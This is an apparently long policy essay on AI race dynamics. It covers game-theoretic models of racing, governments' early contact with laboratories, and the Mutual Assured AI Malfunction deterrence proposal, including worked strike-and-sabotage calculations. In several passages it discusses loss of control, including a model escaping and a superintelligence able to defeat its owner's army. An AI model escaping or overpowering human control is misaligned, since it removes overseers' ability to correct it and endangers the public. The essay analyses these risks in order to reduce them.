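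The board would also need a plan for what happens if the project succeeds. Hastings-Woodhouse wants any decisive advantage to be used without violence, in a way that leaves adversaries their sovereignty and doesn't provoke them to retaliate. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and would turn to diplomacy if it proved impossible. Governments can use her other ideas without centralising AI. Companies could already adopt the right to halt a run and the review of objections, and a ministry could require both in its contracts.

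### How official attention changes researchers

Beall says many people in Washington either hadn't heard that AGI might arrive soon or didn't believe it, and he blames this partly on researchers. Many researchers thought that talking to officials about AGI was an information hazard because it could persuade governments to race. In May 2025 he said the country had about 1,000 days to prepare, or until early 2028, and called the divide between Washington and Silicon Valley a greater threat to the republic than any foreign adversary.

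That comparison is an exhortation, since Beall offers no evidence for it. His account of the silence is more credible because he worked in government, though he doesn't say how many researchers stayed away for this reason. Their fear had some basis. Officials who now discuss AGI often treat it as a contest with China, and Beall's own programme includes ending research partnerships between American universities and Chinese institutions with military ties. Some of those partnerships might be worth ending, but they also let researchers in the two countries discuss safety.

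Governments can protect researchers in ways that their employers can't. Beall expects that leading AI scientists could become targets for assassination and wants the United States and Britain to plan for such attacks. Few researchers would want to go without protection in a dispute between nuclear powers. But if a laboratory's staff have official protection and its work has a classified budget, a foreign government is more likely to treat both as military targets.

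Secrecy can also hold back research that would help everyone. By 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ had devised the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Within a few years, American academics independently discovered and published the same ideas, which became the basis of secure online commerce. Britain kept its own work secret until 1997, which barely delayed others and prevented British companies from using the ideas first. A method for making AI systems safe would be particularly bad to hide, since one careless foreign laboratory that lacked it could endanger the country that hid it.

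Military work can drive away some of the people a ministry most wants. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. But the protest didn't prevent the shift towards military uses. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, including Palantir, and by 2025 Google had dropped its published promise not to build AI for weapons.

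Some industry leaders now want government help to slow down. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the appeal and promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026).

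The accord, which followed 17 days later, includes outside auditors but no commitment on pace. Cynics could point out that a leading company benefits if its rivals slow down, and that praise on social media commits nobody to anything. But companies also face a real legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to delay products may break competition law. Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's vice chairs, heads an agency that enforces that law and could tell companies which safety agreements it would tolerate. That would at least show whether fear of prosecution had stopped them.

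### What early contact could include

Governments can start building working relationships with AI companies and researchers before deciding whether to regulate or take over any laboratory. Cleared advisers are an inexpensive way to start, and the reserve of outside experts that Trump ordered in June could provide them. The reserve should include university scientists and former employees as well as company staff, because company staff are poorly placed to judge a rival's model or their own employer's mistakes.

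Secondments go further by placing people in the other organisation for a year or two. Beall wants technologists in positions of authority rather than advisory roles, and Britain has already recruited some, including Geoffrey Irving, whom UK AISI hired from Google DeepMind to lead its research. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including Palantir's Shyam Sankar and OpenAI's Kevin Weil, as part-time lieutenant colonels. Part-time service is less demanding, but it makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. A secondee should take no part in decisions that affect their company and, ideally, sell their shares in it. Officials should spend time in laboratories too, since they will later have to recognise when a company is playing down a problem.

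Joint exercises would test whether officials, AI companies and researchers can work together. A company could play itself in a scenario where one of its models has escaped, and officials could find out who can disconnect a data centre at night and how long it takes. The company will be more candid if regulators agree beforehand not to use what it says in the exercise against it.

Funding safety research gives a government some influence without requiring access to anyone's secrets. Beall calls for alignment spending to match that of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion at the time. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute and several companies. Universities probably couldn't absorb a sudden increase on Beall's scale, but they could use steady growth, and compute would often help them more than cash.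 Grants that allow open publication would also reassure foreign governments that the work isn't a weapons programme.

Each laboratory and government should also name emergency contacts who are available at any hour, with deputies and a backup line that doesn't depend on the internet. An official could call the laboratory once a month without notice and record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop a model.

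## Whether to race for superintelligence

A government with good early warning and secure laboratories still has to decide how fast it wants AI companies to go. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A government that races avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observed that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

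### The case for racing

The case for racing rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance over states without it. An authoritarian government with that much power might keep it permanently, so he wants the United States and its allies to build superintelligence first.

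An intelligence explosion would make even a short lead valuable. If AI sped up a laboratory's research tenfold, a six-month lead over a rival would amount to five years of progress at today's pace.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his view that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could use part of its lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Other supporters of racing point out that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, and may later use them as research assistants. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too. Delay would also postpone cures for diseases and other benefits.

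Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but give an example that shows why a frightened government might do it. Suppose Washington thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. Building first is then the smaller risk. But the example assumes that American restraint would not affect China's choice. If restraint cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent, holding back would be the smaller risk.

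In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that studies technological competition with China, gave a more detailed plan in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. It reasoned that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did, so the government could afford several "moonshot" programmes at once and improve its chances of success.

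SCSP wanted a large AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region. A general would lead the project and the president's AI adviser would oversee it, much as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. A steering committee would meet for six months and report directly to the president, and a national infrastructure bank would help pay for power and data centres. Running several programmes would protect the country if one failed, but would give foreign spies more targets.

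### The dangers of winning and losing

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that the prospect of this advantage makes racing dangerous. If an American project might one day disarm China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to steal the technology or stop the project by force. By making theft harder, better security could make an attack more tempting.

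They see three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and find all three unconvincing. If China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, the United States would have nobody to race against. If the United States tried to hide its progress, its data centres, electricity use and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. If China thought it was likely to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

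Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a country that could see its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion might risk nuclear war rather than accept permanent inferiority. They compare this to the gamble the United States took over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The danger of war would therefore be greatest near the end of a race, and several calm years at the start would be poor evidence that the race was safe.

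A decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, so a decisive lead probably requires a sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman point out that a sudden leap would leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control, and that methods that worked on one system might fail on a much more capable one. Losing control would also be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's army too.

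Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing reduces the time available for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing whether a system is dangerous, and those tests are far less useful to a developer that cannot risk stopping. Faster AI development would also do little to speed up legislation or a political agreement with China.

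These objections weaken Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead improves safety, because a lead helps only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has announced that it seeks global AI dominance but has shown little concern about alignment. A government could make the claim more believable by publishing, before the race gets close, which test results would make it slow down and by how many months.

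Winning could also endanger the democracy the race was supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of an American superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A rushed, secret project would leave Congress and the public little time to set up safeguards against a coup.

### Would the advantage be decisive?

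Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI would dominate the others. It would need a large lead, because slightly better AI might not be enough to defeat a rival easily. Rivals could prevent such a lead by copying its methods, stealing its model weights or sabotaging its data centres. Turning better AI into military strength also requires factories and weapons, which take time to build.

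This objection doesn't fit easily with the warning about war. A larger advantage from AGI would make winning more valuable, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack. An opponent of racing therefore can't assume a modest advantage when discussing the benefits and a decisive one when discussing the risks. But the risk of war also depends on what each side believes, and China might attack because it feared a decisive advantage that the United States was never going to get.

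The critics' conclusions also overlap because two of the papers share authors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the triple-risk paper with a third person, and both that paper and their own cite *The Manhattan Trap*. The three papers are best read as a developing argument, since none of them contains new data on how governments behave.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that they are unsure whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. In that case, the best preparation may be to build the ability to speed up later. A government can secure its laboratories, maintain its supply of chips and train its armed forces to use AI without starting a race, and these steps will make it stronger if one begins.

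### How a race can start by accident

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. The first state then takes the response as proof that its fears were justified. In a classic 1978 account, the political scientist Robert Jervis stressed that the dilemma gets worse when states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. AI is a particularly hard case because the same data centre can train a model to repair software or to attack it.

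As evidence of China's national ambition, SCSP's memorandum names two Beijing institutes that openly aim to build AGI, although it describes one of them as dedicated to "safe and controllable" systems. It also cites well over $100 billion in Chinese government pledges to the chip industry since the mid-2010s, but China would want its own chips for cars, phones and ordinary weapons even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

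A Chinese analyst could read the memorandum the same way. It lists US "domination" among its objectives and calls for the National Security Council to provide ways to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that others have turned into weapons against the United States. A private organisation wrote it, but the analyst might assume a new president's team would follow its advice.

Budgets can also mislead analysts about how much a country is investing in frontier AI. Most of the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request for AI and autonomy was for uncrewed vehicles and their software, so anyone who saw only the total could badly overestimate the American effort. Defence ministries could reduce this risk by listing spending on frontier AI separately from spending on drones and office software.

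Leaders' public statements are hard to correct. In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds like a commitment to race even if he meant to encourage investors. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans feared a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev had been hiding weakness, and his boasts helped to justify an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind.

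Secret programmes leave rivals guessing, and they can continue after the reason for them is gone. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German atomic bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but the work continued.

Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of an AI race could push China into one. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors are technology companies that would benefit from subsidies and light regulation. Whether or not China is racing, Washington has sent mixed signals about its own intentions. It has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined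 to win a race would be unlikely to do.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view in her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell how close their rivals are. Faster development would shorten that period, and AGI could then help leaders predict how others would react in a crisis. But her argument also assumes that governments could follow rivals' progress through published tests and the amount of computing power rivals use. Racing gives states a reason to hide both, so they might develop AGI faster and still be unable to tell how close their rivals are.

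Sharing safety methods is one way to show that a programme isn't a bid for dominance. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest doing the same with solutions to alignment, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system that reliably follows orders is a more useful weapon, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. Governments could start with methods for detecting deception or shutting a system down.

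### A two-state game

A simple game shows how the risk of disaster changes the choice. Two states each decide whether to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. If either state races, there is a chance *r* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so the payoffs in those cases are multiplied by (1 − *r*). The table gives one state's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other.

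| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 3 | 1 × (1 − *r*) |
| State races | 4 × (1 − *r*) | 2 × (1 − *r*) |

If *r* is zero, racing is better whatever the rival does, because a state that races gets 4 rather than 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 rather than 1 if its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by being careful.

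The payoff from racing against a careful rival falls as *r* rises. At 25 per cent it is 4 × 0.75, or 3, the same as the payoff from being careful. Above 25 per cent, the best reply to a careful rival is to be careful too. The best reply to a racing rival is still to race, because the risk reduces both payoffs in that column by the same proportion. The game then has two stable outcomes, in which either both states are careful or both race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each state wants to be careful as long as it expects the other to be.

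If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, caution is the better choice when *p* is greater than (1 − *r*) ÷ 3*r*.

| Chance of disaster, *r* | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Confidence in the rival needed to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 | None is enough |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.8 | None is enough |
| 25% | 3 | 1.5 | Certainty makes the choices equal |
| 40% | 2.4 | 1.2 | More than 50% |
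| 50% | 2 | 1 | More than 33% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 0.6 | More than 14% |

The greater the danger, the less trust the two states need to hold back. Katzke and Futerman use this to argue that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. They assign each state a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, while a lone racer gets 2 and its careful rival 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. That figure depends on the large gap they chose between 10 and 1, so it doesn't show how good real inspections would need to be.

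A government has good reason to match a rival's caution only if it also believes that the disaster could destroy it even when it races alone and wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with similar payoffs and, to reflect the dangers they describe, first lower only the payoff for mutual racing, from 2 to 1. That makes a race worse for everyone, but racing is still the better choice for each state.

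### What the game leaves out

The two states may disagree about the risk. Suppose Washington puts *r* at 10 per cent and Beijing puts it at 40 per cent. Washington will race no matter what it expects Beijing to do. If Beijing knows this, it will race too, even though it would have preferred that both hold back. Evidence about the danger that both governments trust could therefore do as much to prevent a race as a promise to hold back.

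The risk of war adds to the risk of losing control. Suppose a state that races against a careful rival has a 10 per cent chance of losing control and, if it keeps control, a 20 per cent chance of a war that ruins both states. Neither risk would deter the state by itself, but together they reduce the payoff from racing from 4 to 2.88 (4 × 0.9 × 0.8), less than the 3 it would get by being careful.

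A race between two states is also probably more dangerous than one state racing with a comfortable lead. If *r* is 10 per cent when one state races and 60 per cent when both do, a state does best to race if its rival is careful and to be careful if its rival races. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The state that commits to racing first has the advantage, but both do badly if they commit at the same time.

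Some leaders may consider defeat as bad as extinction. If the payoff for being careful while a rival races is 0 instead of 1, then at a 40 per cent risk a state must be 67 per cent confident, rather than 50 per cent, that its rival will also be careful before it makes sense to be careful itself. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red".

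The game also treats each country as a single player that chooses once, but a company may race against its government's wishes, and states can watch each other and change course. Even if both countries are cautious, a third country or a careless laboratory could cause a disaster.

More elaborate models predict different outcomes for the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of coming second leads players to deploy AI early, no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The simple game allows both outcomes, depending on what each state expects of the other, so a government shouldn't treat any single model as proof that a race is inevitable or avoidable.

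### Knowing how close a rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information about a rival could make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, so a team can move ahead by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score builds AI first, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's level of safety.

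Two other quantities matter. Enmity is how much a team dislikes losing. At 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The weight of ability is the most that a team can gain from skill, compared with the 1 point it can gain by dropping all precautions. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Weight of ability | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone's ability is public |
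|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's ability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind does the same. But more information isn't always worse. In the last row, where enmity is moderate and skill matters little, making everyone's ability public is safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 0 per cent figure in the top row rises to 60 per cent.

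The model partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a large lead makes disaster less likely. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead in ability divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a lead of half a point means a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of a full point means none. But a country that joins a race can't be sure of getting a large lead, and may just make the race closer.

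Armstrong and colleagues reach different conclusions from Kreps partly because the two works address different dangers. Armstrong and colleagues' model covers carelessness by developers. It leaves out war and misjudged intentions, the latter being Kreps's main concern. Even the model's teams that lack information guess the range of possible abilities accurately. Governments that don't know how close a rival is may instead assume the worst, as Americans did during the missile gap, and then act like a leader with a rival just behind it.

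The kind of information governments share therefore matters more than the amount. Evidence that a type of AI system is hard to control raises both sides' estimates of *r*, and could make caution the best choice for each side if the other is also cautious. But a government that learns its rival is only three months behind could decide to skip the tests that would have produced such evidence.

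## Threatening to disable a rival's AI project

A government that thinks its rival is about to build superintelligence might try to stop it by force. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed using that danger as a deterrent. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state would threaten to disable any rival's bid for AI dominance, and each would hold back from its own bid because it expected the others to carry out that threat.

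### What the proposal says

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a superintelligence would threaten other states whether its builder used it to dominate them or lost control of it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay presenting their paper, asks American readers to imagine that Beijing is ahead and close to building AI that improves itself. Readers who would want Washington to sabotage that project can see why Beijing might want to sabotage an American one.

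The response would become harsher in steps:

1. Spies and hackers find out what the rival is building.
2. Saboteurs secretly degrade a training run.
3. An open cyberattack disables data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles, drones or saboteurs destroy them.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with milder actions gives the rival a chance to back down. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds grimmer possibilities, including assassinating leading researchers and setting off nuclear explosions high above the United States.

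Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and competitiveness would keep a country's economy and armed forces strong as AI spreads. The parts can conflict. Limits on chip exports may keep chips away from terrorists, but Beijing could see them as the first act of sabotage.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. MAIM would work by striking first. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's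 nuclear programme. The main difficulty, which that comparison leaves out, is that China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, while Iran had none when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

### Does MAIM already exist?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that the superpowers are already close to this position. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have weak security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. Intelligence services and cyber commands are also already inclined to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it.

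The two countries could attack each other's projects, but deterrence also requires each to expect an attack. Mazarr finds little sign that either government expects one. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their forecast is reasonable, but it implies that the norm has not changed yet.

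History gives some reason to doubt that a superpower would attack a rival's AI project. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear programme, and an American envoy sounded out the Soviet government about it. China had no bomb to retaliate with, and American officials feared what it would do with one. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers still decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

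Delaney divides the descriptive claim into three premises. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. This gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three premises hold. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China acts and the United States does not back down, the outcome planners should fear most. These estimates are one researcher's judgements. Almost all of the published debate is American, so that debate is a weak guide to what Beijing would do.

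### Seeing the project and recognising the line

A state can deter a rival's AI project only if it can observe the project, and satellite photographs don't show what a data centre's chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the deterrence proposal understates how hard it is to observe rivals' progress, and that a sudden advance could catch a government unprepared.

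Hendrycks and his co-authors would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. David Abecassis calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting development of smarter-than-human AI. A state can't credibly threaten to respond when a rival crosses a line if it needs the rival's permission to see whether that has happened. The state could instead threaten something visible, such as a port, but that would be blackmail over a project it hadn't confirmed to be dangerous.

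Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research entirely by themselves. This is sensible because a recursion is the most likely route to a sudden lead. But laboratories are approaching it gradually. If a rival had drawn its line at 25 per cent of research led by AI, Anthropic's self-reported 26 per cent in August 2026 would have forced that rival to decide whether to attack an American company. A developer could raise the share a few percentage points at a time, so that no single increase seemed worth a war.

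In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The comparison supports vague thresholds for events that both sides would recognise, such as a blackout, which has a time, a place and victims, but two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory had automated its research.

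MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Inspectors can see factories and buildings, and a state that detected a violation would have more time to respond. But such a line would also prevent much harmless AI and require both countries to stop well short of superintelligence, which neither has agreed to do.

### Would an attack stop the project?

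According to MIRI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means threatening to stop a state's project from succeeding, rather than on punishment that would leave the state worse off even if the project succeeded. The threatened attacks therefore have to be capable of stopping the project.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would disable a rival's AI project. Engineers monitor a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop games that Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development without halting it. He admits that the sample is limited. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets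 in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

An attacker may not need to hit all of a rival's data centres, because a few very large sites do much of the frontier training. Losing two or three could delay a developer by months. Six months might be enough for a trailing country to catch up or for the two governments to negotiate, but the attack might also lead the victim to continue in secret. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger clandestine nuclear programme.

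Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible, because a developer that expects to fail has less reason to start. This is true of deterrence by denial. But they also say that early attacks would signal to the developer that it had crossed a line, and an anonymous attack can't do that reliably, because engineers whose training run collapses may blame their own code or the wrong country.

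### A worked example

Suppose that a state would lose 100 units if a rival's project succeeded. A strike has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war in which the state would lose 300, so the expected loss from war is 30. If the project has a 40 per cent chance of success, the strike prevents an expected loss of 20 (half of 40) and isn't worthwhile. At 80 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 40 and is worthwhile. The break-even point is 60 per cent.

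Even a credible threat works only if it persuades the builder to stop. Suppose the builder values success at 100, would also lose 300 in a war, and gets nothing if it stops. The table shows what each side can expect if the builder continues and the attacker strikes.

| Project's chance of success without a strike | Attacker, if strikes work 50% of the time | Builder, if strikes work 50% of the time | Attacker, if strikes work 75% of the time | Builder, if strikes work 75% of the time |
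|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −10 | −10 | 0 | −20 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | +15 | −15 |
| 80% | +10 | +10 | +30 | −10 |

If the strike has a 50 per cent chance of success, the threat never works. At 40 per cent, the builder would stop if it believed the threat, but it has no reason to believe it because striking would leave the attacker worse off. At 80 per cent, the threat is believable, but the builder still does better by continuing. If the strike's chance of success is 75 per cent, the threat is believable and would make the builder stop at either 60 or 80 per cent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the strike's reliability, which is the quantity planners know least about.

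A covert cyberattack with a 10 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 1 per cent chance of war would be worthwhile whenever the project's chance of success exceeded 30 per cent. States are therefore much more likely to use lower-risk sabotage of this kind than more drastic attacks. But it would hardly deter the builder, since nine attacks in ten would fail.

The answers depend heavily on the assumed numbers. If the loss from a war were set at 1,000, the 50 per cent strike would never be worthwhile, even against a project that was certain to succeed.

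### Why the threat becomes credible late

Few leaders would risk a war to stop a project early on, because its success is still uncertain. The threat becomes believable as success gets closer, when the attacker has the least time to confirm what is happening. Suppose a recursion lasts six months and the project's chance of success rises steadily from 40 to 100 per cent. It passes 60 per cent after two months, which leaves four months to detect the change, decide and attack. If the recursion lasts three weeks, the attacker has only two weeks.

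Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. MIRI thinks it could be too short for rivals to respond. Nobody has observed a recursion, so planners can't assume that rivals would have enough time. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also doubt that the threat would be believable. As Mazarr summarizes the argument, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack.

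The builder can also use the time to move part of its work to protected sites. If this cut the strike's chance of success from 50 to 35 per cent, a strike at 80 per cent would prevent an expected loss of only 28. Striking would no longer be worthwhile, so the attacker might prefer to act before the builder finished moving. Hendrycks and Khoja warn for this reason that drastic hardening could look like an escalation. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's article goes further and suggests that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre during construction.

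The victim may also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney points out that attacks on AI data centres would be a smaller step if an unrelated war had already begun over Taiwan. A threat that nobody believed in peacetime could then quickly become credible.

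### The danger of attacking by mistake

The most serious criticism is that MAIM would make war more likely. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" because neither would know when the critical moment had arrived. In the worked example, a government whose analysts mistook a 40 per cent project for an 80 per cent one would attack when it should have waited.

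Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that without agreed red lines and steps for escalation, frightened states might attack with even less warning. They also reject the charge that MAIM is coercive, and argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war. They are right that poor information would be dangerous under any policy, but adopting the threat would add other dangers. Officers would have to choose targets and gain access to the rival's networks in advance, and a rival that discovered this access couldn't be sure whether it was meant for a warning or a full attack. A leader who had promised to respond if a rival crossed a certain line would also find it harder to ignore a doubtful report that it had done so.

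*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt a state into a preventive war. It considers what would happen if AGI radically altered the balance of power, as some technologists expect. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper to support their doubts about such a war.

Clark (2025) concludes from the same research, in *Import AI 430*, that belief in powerful AI could itself make war more likely. Officials need to understand the technology to prepare for it, but those who become convinced that it will decide the fate of nations may be more willing to attack. Anyone briefing a minister on superintelligence should therefore explain the doubts about a decisive advantage as carefully as the danger. Mazarr doubts that any single moment would make one country dominant, because he thinks superintelligence will emerge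 in many small steps, and in some fields before others. If he is right, a preventive attack would rarely make sense, though leaders might still launch one if they thought he was wrong.

### Rewarding restraint

A threat works better if the rival believes it will be safe if it complies. Rehman and colleagues object that a state that stops its project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could still steer a determined rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. But this is a more modest aim than preventing superintelligence.

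The threat may fail if the builder has no assurance that the other side will not secretly build its own system. Suppose the builder sees a 20 per cent chance of this if it stops and none if it continues, and values that outcome at −100. Stopping is then worth −20. Continuing with a 75 per cent chance of a strike is worth −10 (the last row of the table), so the builder continues. If inspections cut the chance of cheating to 5 per cent, stopping would be worth −5 and the threat would work.

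An American president could promise never to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but the promise would be hard to believe because the usual pressures to keep it would disappear once the United States was dominant. Delaney suggests building a prohibition on overthrowing foreign governments into the AI itself, though he expects Washington to be reluctant. Chinese officials would also need a way to check that the prohibition was real and that nobody could remove it. A mutual slowdown is easier to believe because each side can watch what the other does before taking its next step.

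### What a cautious planner could adopt

Governments can use parts of this work without threatening anyone. They could start by setting limits for their own laboratories. The United States, for example, could announce that no American developer may let AI run a full research programme without human approval, and specify which officials must agree to an exception. Rivals would learn which activity Washington considered dangerous, and Washington would have to detect violations only at home.

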